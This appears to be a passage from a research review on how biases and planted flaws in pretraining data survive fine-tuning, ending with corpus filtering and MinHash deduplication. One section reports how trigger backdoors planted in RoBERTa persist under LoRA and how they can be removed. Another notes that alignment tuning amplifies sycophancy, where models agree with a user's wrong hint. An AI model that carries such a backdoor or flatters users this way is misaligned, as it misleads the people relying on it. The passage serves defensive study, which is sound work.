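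With fixed features, attacks succeeded more often against models adapted from the altered source across the target tasks. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. However, ResNet-18 was unusually susceptible. In tests of several other architectures adapted to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the flaw transferred to all of them with fixed features, but all were more robust than ResNet-18 with full fine-tuning. The evidence that planted flaws survive full fine-tuning is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence that they survive when features are fixed.

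Putting the square on more of the dog photographs made the source model more sensitive to it, as expected. More surprisingly, the adapted models showed no clear trend. One plausible reason is that a new classifier can use the square whenever the representation encodes it, no matter how heavily the discarded last layer relied on it. If natural flaws behave the same way, filtering out most of the flawed images may help much less than the fraction removed suggests.

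The researchers also tried to remove the flaw by adding the square to target images at random, regardless of class. This worked when all the layers could change, but some of the bias remained when only the last layer could. The last layer can reduce its weights on features that respond to the square, but this lowers accuracy if the same features also help to recognise the target classes. Full fine-tuning can instead change the earlier layers so that the features used to recognise those classes no longer respond to the square.

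### Dogs with people, and age with gender

Yellow squares rarely occur in the corners of real photographs, so Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural features. From MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they built a source dataset in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then adapted the resulting model to photographs of 485 cats and 485 dogs, none of which included people. The adapted model was still highly sensitive to people under both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning. The target data contained nothing that could correct the association, much as in the linear example.

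A comparison model whose source data contained no people also reacted slightly when people were present. The researchers suspect it was responding to other objects in those photographs. This doesn't explain the biased model's much stronger reaction, but it means that a difference between images with and without people is not entirely due to the people.

The second natural case is harder to explain with the linear argument. The task was to classify faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as young or old. The biased source set had 4,000 young women and 4,000 old men, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The balanced one had 2,500 of each. Salman and colleagues adapted both source models to three target sets in which gender carried no information about age:

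| Target set | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only women | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

On all three sets, with fixed features and with full fine-tuning, the model with the biased source remained more sensitive to gender than the one with the balanced source. This is unsurprising for the only-women set, which contains no men to counter the source model's association between men and old age. But unlike the randomly placed yellow squares, equal numbers of men and women did not undo the bias.

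Two differences probably account for this. First, a yellow square is easy to separate from everything else in a picture, while many features that indicate age, such as hair and skin texture, also vary with gender. Second, the source and target tasks were the same, so the source model already classified most target faces correctly and fine-tuning had few errors to learn from. The paper tests neither explanation directly. One could check the second by adapting the same source model to an unrelated task on faces.

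### The overlay test

In both cases the researchers had exaggerated the bias by choosing the source images. To look for flaws already in ImageNet, they picked cues that are associated with one of its categories and easy to paste onto a photograph, such as a round yellow shape for "tennis ball" and a chain-like pattern for "chainlink fence". Pasting either cue onto ImageNet photographs shifted a pretrained model's predictions towards the corresponding category.

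They then pasted the same cues onto test images from CIFAR-10, whose classes are all vehicles and animals, with none for tennis balls or fences. Models adapted from ImageNet assigned a disproportionate share of the altered images to particular classes, whether their features were kept fixed or the whole model was fine-tuned. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 spread their predictions almost evenly across the classes. The fence also affected adapted classifiers of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the tennis ball affected adapted classifiers of aircraft.

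The tennis ball example is closer to ordinary practice than the yellow square, but it shows the cause less clearly. An ImageNet model has learned much besides tennis balls that a model trained from scratch has not, so it may have a richer response to any prominent object. Retraining the source model without the "tennis ball" category would isolate the cause, as comparing the altered and original versions of ImageNet did for the square.

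Anyone with a pretrained model can run the overlay test without access to its pretraining corpus. They adapt the model, paste a suspect cue onto every test image, and compare how often the model predicts each class with and without the cue. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an accurate model that ignores the cue should predict each class about 1,000 times. If the model assigns 4,000 of the 10,000 images to one class after a fence is pasted onto them, it is reacting to the fence. A model trained from scratch on the target data serves as a control, as it did for Salman and colleagues. A scrambled patch of the same size would be a useful second control, because any patch hides part of the picture.

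The test can only find cues that somebody thinks to try and that can be pasted onto an image. Old age, for example, can't be added to a face without changing much else. The test also measures a reaction under artificial conditions, so a developer still has to judge how often the cue will appear in real use.

### Transformers and low-rank fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from a small convolutional network, and newer models are usually transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and components called attention heads control which patches it draws information from. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found that one of the 144 heads in a model pretrained on ImageNet often concentrated on the top-left corner of chest X-rays, where hospitals print text. They counted an X-ray as affected if the head gave that corner more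 than twice as much attention as the centre. Of 200 X-rays, 123 were affected before fine-tuning, 122 after fine-tuning the last two layers and 125 after fine-tuning all layers.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that full fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, but a difference of two images is far too small to support that. They fine-tuned on only 200 images, at a learning rate of roughly 0.00001 in the relevant layer, so the head had little opportunity to change. It's also unclear whether the head affects diagnoses. When they disabled it in a classifier already fine-tuned on X-rays, 10 of 200 predictions changed, and predictions for affected images were no more likely to change than the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other components carry the same information, but the head might also just have little influence on the output.

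The clearest recent evidence for language models concerns planted triggers and LoRA, which learns a small correction to frozen weights. *Obliviate* (2024) compared ways of adapting RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after an attack had made it produce a chosen representation whenever a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning a small number of parameters left the representation close to the planted one, while full fine-tuning changed it enough for the model to predict the right label. *Obliviate* attributes the difference to the number of neurons that training can change.

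Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the small size of the correction is not the main problem. In their account the correction is too weak, and it doesn't point in the right directions. They analyse a single linear layer, in which the correct label is sure to beat the attacker's label if

scale of the correction > (b / a) × (P / L)

P and L are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the LoRA correction, which are the most that each can stretch an input. The quantity b is how strongly the trigger pulls towards the attacker's label, and a is how strongly the correction favours the right label on ordinary text, minus how much the trigger disturbs it. With illustrative values of b = 0.5, a = 0.25, P = 20 and L = 0.5, the scale would have to exceed 80, while developers commonly use 1 or 2. Luong and Chen measured P and L in BERT and RoBERTa models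 and found that L was much smaller than P in every layer.

They also offer a reason why the correction stays weak. A poisoned BERT model trained on film reviews already classified 86% of a different set of reviews correctly before any fine-tuning, so LoRA had little left to learn. The same may have happened with the CelebA faces. Their remedy, which strengthens the correction during and after training and pushes it away from the main directions of the pretrained weights, substantially lowered attack success rates. The planted association remains in the frozen weights, but the correction outweighs it.

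In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied flaws that are less extreme and more diffuse than a planted trigger. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to the same treatment with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, using LoRA with a relatively large correction and three random seeds. If the biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have shown similar biases.

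Instead, models resembled others built from the same pretrained model. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping separates the models, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.10 when the researchers grouped them by pretrained model and 0.03 when they grouped them by instruction data. Fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern. But 0.10 is a weak separation, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their corpora, so the experiment can't show that the biases came from the pretraining text.

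Bias scores can also change sharply during instruction tuning. The "belief valid" bias is a tendency to let prior beliefs influence judgements of logical validity. OLMo's score for it went from 0.04 before instruction tuning to −0.32 after, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. Both pretrained models showed little of the bias, but similar training moved them in opposite directions. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent tendency that instruction tuning brings out. If so, testing only the pretrained model would miss it.

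### Frozen models whose biases did not follow them

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) report a result in *From Global to Local* that seems to contradict the fixed-feature experiments. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias. They connected each frozen CLIP model to the same frozen language model through a small network, and trained only that network on describing images and answering questions about them. They compared bias before and after adaptation for 28 combinations of bias measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone, and found no statistically significant correlation in any of them, though the strongest was 0.61.

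With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The two studies also compared different things. Salman and colleagues compared a source model that had a particular flaw with one that didn't, and tested the exact cue they had planted. Ramos and colleagues compared models that all had some social bias, using broad measures such as whether captions were equally good for men and women.

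The amount of adaptation matters too. The connector was trained first on 558,000 captioned images and then on instruction data, and it had to translate every CLIP model's representation into a form that one language model could use. Ramos and colleagues measured how similarly the models arranged the same set of images. The average similarity rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training, so little variation was left for the original biases to explain. Two adapted models can become this similar and still share a flaw that both source models had.

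## How much inherited bias the fine-tuning data can overwrite

Fine-tuning can remove an inherited bias only if the target data contain examples on which the bias causes mistakes. The number of examples needed varies a lot between tasks, and published results conflict on whether the source model or the fine-tuning data matters more. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers adapted their models and what they counted as bias.

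### A source model that had learned gender

To make gender dominate a source model's representation, Wang and Russakovsky trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from scratch to tell men from women in CelebA's celebrity photographs. They trained three comparison models to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each model on 1,024 photographs to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes.

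The bias measure compares groups by false positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the classifier labels as having it. If a classifier labels 12% of women without earrings and 2% of men without earrings as wearing them, the gap is 0.10.

For seven of the 11 attributes, the gender-trained source model led to no larger a gap than the most biased of the three comparison models. It led to a larger gap for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. The seven may include some small inherited effects, because a gap had to exceed the worst of the three to count. Still, fine-tuning on about a thousand images was often enough to make this source model no worse than an ordinary one.

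Two properties of the target task helped predict which attributes were at risk. One is the correlation level, the share of women among the people who have the attribute. With equal numbers of men and women in the data, 50% means no correlation, and the further the level is from 50%, the more a ready-made gender detector helps reduce the loss. The other is how salient the attribute is compared with gender. To measure this, the researchers trained a network on faces in which the two always occurred together, then tested it on every combination to see which one it had learned. Glasses are very salient, while a slightly open mouth is not. Bias transferred more when the correlation was stronger and the attribute was less salient. Both effects were statistically significant, but their sizes are uncertain because the regression had only 22 observations and its confidence intervals were wide (0.53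 to 3.85 for correlation, 0.27 to 2.34 for salience).

The third factor was the amount of fine-tuning data, which the researchers varied from 16 images to about 130,000. For earrings, the gender-trained and comparison sources gave similar gaps from about 512 images onwards. For eyebags, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, this took about 4,096 images. A network trained from scratch was less biased than one fine-tuned from either source, but much less accurate until the dataset was very large.

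Collecting more fine-tuning data is not a safe remedy for inherited bias if the new data are just as skewed. In a supplementary experiment on MS-COCO's everyday scenes, Wang and Russakovsky selected the half of the photographs in which objects best predicted people's gender. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 of these images widened the difference between a gender-trained source and a comparison source. They suspect the data were so skewed that relying on gender remained useful.

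### Changing what the fine-tuning set contains

A developer can also change the correlation level in the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky tried this with MoCo, a network pretrained without labels by matching altered copies of photographs. They fine-tuned it on 1,024 images to detect eyebags, and always tested it on a set where only 20% of the people with eyebags were women. They changed the fine-tuning data either by selecting different images or by keeping the same images and giving the scarce kinds more weight. AUC here is the probability that a random face with eyebags gets a higher score than a random face without them.

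| Women among faces with eyebags | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A gap of −0.46 means that if the classifier wrongly labeled 10% of women as having eyebags, it would wrongly label 56% of men. Raising the share of women among the positive examples from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths with no loss of AUC. In a set with 500 positive examples, that means 150 women instead of 100. At 40% the gap almost disappeared, but AUC fell by 0.03. Some loss is expected because most people with eyebags in the test set are men, so a classifier that stops using gender loses a useful clue. Reweighting requires no new photographs, but it removed less of the gap. With only 128 images, the researchers needed larger changes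 to get a similar effect.

These figures don't measure how much *inherited* bias the new data removed. MoCo had no gender labels in pretraining, and the fine-tuning set linked eyebags to men, so fine-tuning could have caused much of the original gap. The better evidence for overwriting is that different source models converged as the data grew. For someone deploying the classifier, though, the total gap is what matters, and the table shows that fairly small changes in the data affect it.

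Similar changes help when the source corpus under-represents something. Wang and Russakovsky treated pairs of attributes, such as blond and brown hair, as two forms of one category ("light hair"). After fine-tuning on 128 images, a source model that had learned only the first form scored 0.124 lower in AUC on the second form than a source model that had learned the second. After fine-tuning on 1,024 images, the gap was 0.036. These fine-tuning sets contained both forms equally. In a harder setting, the second form supplied only 10% of the positive examples. Raising that share to 30% compensated for the worse source model in 6 of 12 pairs with 128 images and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

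Another experiment tested the same idea with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. The fine-tuning set had 128 images, 90% from MS-COCO, whose photographs come mostly from richer regions, and the rest from Dollar Street. A model pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of Dollar Street's objects, while one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically varied collection, recognised 13.1%. Doubling Dollar Street's share of the fine-tuning set to 20%, which added about 13 of its photographs, raised the ImageNet model to 21.7%, a larger gain than pretraining on GeoDE instead of ImageNet.

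However, the absolute accuracies are oddly low. The test counts an answer as correct if the right object is among the model's top five labels. With 15 objects, five random guesses would include the right one a third of the time, so either the labels came from a much longer list or the models had learned very little. The comparison is suggestive, but too weak to base a data budget on.

### What a better source model can't fix

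Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose as a general rule that pretraining helps with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, but not when those data cover every kind of input in misleading proportions. If 90% of the cats in the data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model will learn to use the setting to tell them apart, regardless of its pretraining. The tests with tinted and upside-down photographs fit this rule.

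One study compared 55 pretrained models with models trained from scratch on ImageNet, measuring how much better the pretrained models did on new test sets than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. Some gained a lot on sketches of ImageNet's objects, but none gained more than 1.8 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that closely resembles the original. ImageNet-V2 may simply contain harder photographs, in which case it doesn't test bias. A comparison within the sketches is more convincing, because pretraining helped more on sketches that looked unlike ImageNet photographs than on sketches that resembled them.

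The rule suggests that pretraining should supply breadth and a small, carefully built fine-tuning set should supply the right associations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. They took photographs of women, used an image editor to change each person's hair from blond to non-blond or the reverse, and included both versions. Everything except the hair was therefore equally common among blond and non-blond examples. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images, none of which showed men, had higher accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour it handled worst than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

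Editing also worked better than balancing the number of examples in each group. The two examples in an edited pair are almost identical except for the label, whereas balanced groups can still differ in age, lighting or hairstyle.

### Text classifiers that reach the same bias from any start

The best-known evidence against worrying about the source model comes from Steed and colleagues, who tested the bias transfer hypothesis on RoBERTa. One task was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography, using over 400,000 biographies. They removed the pronouns from the text but kept a record of them. They measured bias as the true positive rate for biographies with "she" divided by the rate for those with "he". For example, if the classifier recognises 60% of female surgeons and 78% of male ones, the ratio is 0.77.

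The other task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For this task, the paper describes bias as the classifier's false positive rate on harmless comments that mention a group, such as gay or Jewish people, relative to its rate on all harmless comments. The printed formula instead describes toxic comments that the classifier misses, but the text and examples all concern harmless comments that it flags.

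Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, the researchers added random noise to its word embeddings, used a projection method to subtract a bias component from its representations, or replaced its pretrained weights with random ones. These changes had little effect on bias in the biographies task. Across the 28 occupations, bias in the model fine-tuned from pretrained weights had a correlation of 0.93 with bias in the model fine-tuned from random weights. After the projection, the classifier still recognised male surgeons as surgeons at 1.3 times the rate for female surgeons.

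This is more consistent with the results on faces than it first appears. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 biographies, about 70 times as many examples as the eyebags classifier needed before its source model stopped affecting its bias. With that much labelled data, a network can learn the gender patterns in the data even if it inherited none from pretraining.

The case is weaker for toxic comments. The correlation between the two starts, pretrained and random weights, was 0.64, and the classifier that started from random weights was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one. Starting from random weights also lowered the median bias modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

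Steed and colleagues used regressions to compare the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data as possible sources of bias. In the biographies, an increase of ten percentage points in an occupation's share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio, while RoBERTa's association between pronouns and occupations had almost no effect. For the ordinary pretrained model, that association explained 3% of the variation in downstream bias, and adding the share of "she" biographies raised the figure to 50%. For toxic comments, the equivalent step raised it only from 7% to 29%. The fine-tuning data therefore predicted bias better than the pretrained model did in both tasks, but most of the variation for toxic comments remained unexplained.

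If the fine-tuning data cause the bias, changing them should reduce it. Steed and colleagues dropped biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, and the bias barely changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original pattern). They point out that counts are only a proxy for what the text contains. Suppose that female surgeons' biographies mention teaching more often and male surgeons' mention operations more often. Balancing the numbers leaves that difference in place, and the classifier can still use operations to identify surgeons. The edited photographs of women avoided this problem because each pair differed only in hair.

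The researchers also tried deleting comments that mention a group. When they deleted all of them, a classifier that started from random weights lost its original pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09), but the pretrained one kept it (0.93). This is what we would expect from the linear argument about directions that training doesn't change. If "gay" never appears in the fine-tuning data, the classifier makes no errors on the word, so training doesn't correct what RoBERTa had already learned about it. A fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Deleting mentions is therefore a bad way to overwrite a pretrained association. Adding harmless comments that use the word should work better, because the association causes mistakes on those examples.

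### When repairs made before fine-tuning survive

Steed and colleagues conclude that fixing the source model is mostly futile in the cases they studied. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) got more encouraging results with a different fix. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model again on new data, this time without the penalty.

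The main measure of bias compares the false positive rate for sentences that mention each group with the overall rate, and adds up the differences. When both stages used posts from the same dataset, applying the penalty in the first stage lowered the final score from 17.7 to 10.0. Applying it during a single round of fine-tuning on the target data gave a lower score, 4.8. When the two stages used different hate-speech datasets, the penalty had a smaller effect, lowering the score from 14.0 to 12.2 with the datasets in one order and from 8.3 to 6.9 in the reverse order. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

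In a test of gender bias, the extra training stage widened the gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, even with mitigation. The task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. RoBERTa had a gap of 8.0 when fine-tuned directly. Training it first to predict occupations raised the gap to 10.5, and adding mitigation to that stage reduced it only to 9.3.

The projection edits RoBERTa's representations without regard to any task, and fine-tuning can easily learn the association again, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the whole network to do a closely related job without the offending words. Jin and colleagues also found that the gradient of the network's reliance on those words was smaller afterwards, so the first steps of further fine-tuning changed that reliance less. A repair probably lasts longer the closer it is to the eventual task, which doesn't help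 a developer who doesn't know that task in advance.

Freezing the repaired layers protected the repair in one of three tests, where the bias score fell from 12.2 to 7.8 with some loss of performance. In another, freezing reduced accuracy from 81% to 65% on harmless news sentences that mention a group. In the third, it reduced accuracy on ordinary tweets in African American English by a similar amount. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen network has fewer ways to fit the new data and relies on simple, spurious cues.

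### Swapping the instruction data

In studies of instruction tuning, the pretrained model plays a much larger role. Itzhak and colleagues tested for 32 cognitive biases and found that the pretrained model shaped the pattern of bias more than the instruction data did. They tuned both OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each model's instruction data, a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo-7B's developers had used Tulu-2, a collection of dialogues, and T5-11B's had used Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks.

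The instruction data did have an effect. In a comparison of responses to individual scenarios, rather than averages for each bias, grouping the models by instruction data was better than chance, with a silhouette score of 0.034, against 0.066 for grouping by pretrained model. The bias scores are also noisy. After OLMo was retrained on its own instruction data, its scores, averaged over three seeds, had a correlation of only 0.49 with those of the official version. For T5, the correlation was 0.59. Part of the mismatch comes from using LoRA and a reduced copy of Flan.

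There are two reasons to doubt that these biases come from the pretraining corpus. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size, and LoRA may overwrite less than full fine-tuning would. The follow-up on Llama 2 and Mistral helps with both problems, since those models have similar designs, nominally have 7 billion parameters each, and were fully fine-tuned. But it included only six models, which other people had trained under conditions the researchers did not control. Pretraining one architecture on several corpora and then tuning every copy identically would settle the question, but Itzhak and colleagues considered that too expensive.

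*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) covers more than 780 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training), including 25 recipes for the pretraining data and 10 random seeds. Social biases appeared very early in pretraining. Overall bias then stayed stable through post-training (the instruction tuning and preference training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant), though some types of bias shifted slightly. This is good evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't overwrite social bias. The timing alone doesn't show whether the bias came from the text or the architecture.

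Studies of the models' internals provide similar evidence. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 model through eight post-training checkpoints and found that the neurons linked to social bias stayed in nearly the same layers. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), weight changes that reduced bias in the pretrained Llama and Mistral models also worked when applied to the instruction-tuned versions. This suggests that instruction tuning did not thoroughly reorganise how the models encode bias.

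Low-rank tuning (LoRA) may not be the main reason inherited bias survives either. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two vision models and two language models and found no consistent difference in fairness between groups. In many cases LoRA was as fair or fairer. But the paper did not track a known flaw from source to target, so its result is compatible with the experiments in which planted triggers survived LoRA but not full fine-tuning.

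Post-training can also create biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined errors induced by a hint in the prompt, such as agreeing with a wrong answer that the user has suggested. Pretrained models almost never followed these hints, but their representations already contained a faint trace of the relevant direction. Alignment tuning amplified it three- to fivefold and caused it to control the output, so a developer who audited only the pretrained model would have missed the problem.

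### Why the answers differ

Some of the conflict comes from how bias is measured. A correlation shows whether a bias keeps its pattern, so it can stay high even as the bias shrinks. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave language models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded how much more often a model chose each occupation for "he" than for "she". They did this both when the model simply continued the text and when a prompt asked it a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two settings was at least 0.94 in every model. Yet in Llama 3 70B the average size of the bias fell from 22% to 10%. A researcher could therefore accurately report either that the bias transferred almost perfectly or that more than half of it went away.

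Using one measure throughout also makes a high correlation more likely. Earlier studies of text often compared two unrelated quantities, such as the distance between word vectors and the error rate of a classifier, and found little connection. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that this mismatch could explain some of those null results. Their own test has the opposite weakness. It uses the same sentences before and after prompting, so it can't show whether the bias would carry over to a different task.

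The study of ten CLIP models, where none of 28 correlations between upstream and downstream bias was significant, has a related problem. A CLIP model's measured bias can depend on which photographs are used to test it. Ramos and colleagues also ranked 29 CLIP models by gender bias on a full collection of photographs and again on subsets of it. The full ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on watermarked photographs, −0.01 with the one on sports and −0.12 with the one on guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest bias on photographs with guitars. If a model's bias on one set of photographs can't predict its bias on another, it is unlikely to predict the bias of a captioning system built on that model.

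The other differences are in design:

| Study | What adaptation could change | Target data | Did the source model's bias matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Russakovsky | All layers | 16 to 130,000 faces | For 4 of 11 attributes at 1,024 images, fading as data grew |
| Steed and colleagues | All layers | About 130,000 comments or 400,000 biographies | Hardly for biographies, somewhat for comments |
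| Itzhak and colleagues | A low-rank correction | About 350,000 instructions | Yes, more than the instruction data |
| Ramos and colleagues | A connector between two frozen models | 558,000 captioned images, then instructions | No consistent link |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Nothing | Up to 100 examples in the prompt | Yes, strongly |

Instruction tuning used as many examples as tuning on the biographies did, so the number of examples can't explain the table by itself. The two sets differ in how directly their examples bear on the bias. Every biography has a label for what the test measures. Few instructions can have anything to do with whether a model prefers "90% survival" to "10% mortality", so tuning on them produces few errors that would correct that preference.

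Freezing layers doesn't fully explain why bias persists. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. But Salman and colleagues also found that a link between gender and age survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces, far more than the eyebags classifiers needed to converge. Their source model had already learned the target task, whereas a model trained on gender has to learn to detect eyebags almost from scratch.

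### Choosing how to adapt a model

With prompting alone, the choice of model matters most, because the user can't overwrite the bias it inherited. Prompts can still reduce that bias. Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 100 examples that contradicted occupational stereotypes, concentrated on the occupations where it was most biased, and its average bias fell from 28% to 15%. Statements that inverted the stereotypes ("all flutists are men") reversed the bias in three of four models but not in Falcon 40B, so a prompt that works on one model needs to be tested again on another.

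Somebody with a few hundred labelled examples should compare several source models on the target task, because inherited bias showed up most clearly with that amount of data. With several thousand, the make-up of the fine-tuning set probably matters more than the source model. Full fine-tuning is then the better default, because frozen layers limit what the new data can correct. LoRA is a reasonable substitute if the concern is fairness in general. If the source model has a particular known flaw, it's worth trying both full fine-tuning and LoRA and comparing the results.

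The fine-tuning data should include examples on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Matched pairs are best where editing is possible, then newly collected counterexamples, then reweighting. Balanced data also combine well with a good source model. On satellite images from later years and neglected regions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining fixed largely different mistakes from retraining the last layer on balanced data, and that using both fixed most of the mistakes that either fixed alone.

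Wang and Russakovsky argue that fine-tuning is the natural place to intervene, since the people building an application know best what harm it could do. Their argument is persuasive for a classifier with one task and a known list of sensitive attributes, but much less so for a general assistant, because its users think of new tasks after release and nobody can collect counterexamples for a bias they haven't thought of.

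## How flaws are found in a corpus and removed before training

Developers clean a pretraining corpus mostly with programs, since nobody can read trillions of tokens. These programs run in stages, each of which finds a different kind of flaw. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a current pipeline called Datakit. The Marin project, which trains language models in the open, uses Datakit to combine 152 public datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Other organisations had already extracted most of this text from web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a language model, is a better guide to the first stages because it describes a pipeline that starts from the raw crawl.

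### From a web page to candidate text

Suppose a crawler saves an English-language page about a small village in France. The file contains a description of the village along with navigation menus, a cookie notice and a lot of code. An extraction program strips out the code and tries to keep only the main text.

Simple rules then delete pages that are unlikely to be useful. Olmo 3's developers removed pages from blocked spam and adult sites, and pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves heavily, or contained common spam phrases. They also used a small classifier to keep only English pages. These rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. They take little compute because they mostly count characters and words, but they can't detect a stereotype or a false statement, so they would keep the village page.

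Extraction can also add artefacts. The developers of Olmo 3 and of DCLM-Baseline, another web corpus, both used a program called Resiliparse to extract text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, note that Resiliparse very often put line breaks between sentences in DCLM-Baseline. A model trained on that corpus will probably learn to do the same.

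A newer approach replaces both extraction and rules with a language model. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes a system that gives the model a page's raw HTML and a written description of useful training text. The model either turns the page into training text or discards it. From the same crawl, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline, and models trained on them predicted text better. Running a language model over the whole web is too expensive, so a set of much smaller models imitates its choices. They agree with it on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page, which leaves 54 million disagreements per billion pages. Finding out why a model wrongly discarded a page is also harder than looking up a fixed rule that did so.

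### Finding near-copies

The next stage removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find because a hash function turns each document into a short number, called a hash, and identical documents get the same number. Removing exact copies cut Olmo 3's web corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. But if two copies of the village page have different dates at the bottom, their hashes will be completely different.

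To find near-copies, developers need a measure of similarity. A common one is

s = distinct five-word sequences in both documents / distinct five-word sequences in either

If the village page has 204 words, it contains 200 five-word sequences. Suppose the website uses the same template for another village and changes five words, spaced well apart. Each change breaks five sequences, so the two pages share 175 of the 225 sequences that occur in either, a similarity of 0.78.

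Calculating this for every pair is impractical, because 18.71 billion documents form about 175 billion billion pairs. MinHash avoids this by applying a random hash function to every five-word sequence in a document and storing only the smallest result. For the two village pages, each of the 225 sequences is equally likely to have the smallest value. The pages store the same value if that sequence is one of the 175 they share, which happens with probability 175/225, or s.

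One such match is weak evidence, so the program repeats this with many hash functions and arranges the results in b groups of r values. It treats two documents as a possible match if all r values agree in at least one group. The probability of a match is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, finds near-duplicate documents by comparing 14 groups of eight hash values. If two documents have a similarity of 0.75, all eight values in a given group match with probability 0.75^8, or about 10%. The program finds the pair if at least one group matches. The chance that none of the 14 groups matches is 0.9^14, or about 23%, so the program finds the pair about 77% of the time.

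| Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

The two village pages have an 87% chance of being matched. If they differed in ten words instead of five, their similarity would fall to 0.6 and the chance to 21%, even though 95% of the words would still be the same. Near-copies with scattered edits are therefore easy to miss, especially when the documents are short.

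Because some matches are false, developers often check them more carefully. Olmo 3's developers calculated the actual similarity within each cluster of candidates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, though its pipeline still accepts some false matches to run faster. Developers must then choose which copy to keep. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled copy, so a false match between the two village pages would remove one village's page from the corpus.

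Neither method removes a passage that recurs inside otherwise different documents, such as a standard footer. To remove such passages, Olmo 3's developers searched for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes and deleted extra copies, keeping at least one of each. This removed 14% of the remaining text. The three steps together left 9.7 billion documents.

Datakit's deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens, or 8.4% of its tokens. This stage accounts for over 99% of the tokens that cleaning removes, which is the only sense in which the pipeline removes "most tokens during deduplication", as Held writes in a diagram caption. The share is small compared with Olmo 3's, probably because the source datasets had already been through some deduplication. The remaining duplication is largely overlap between those datasets. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports a similar figure, 11.6%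 of tokens, for another collection of curated datasets, where most of the overlap was between datasets derived from Common Crawl.

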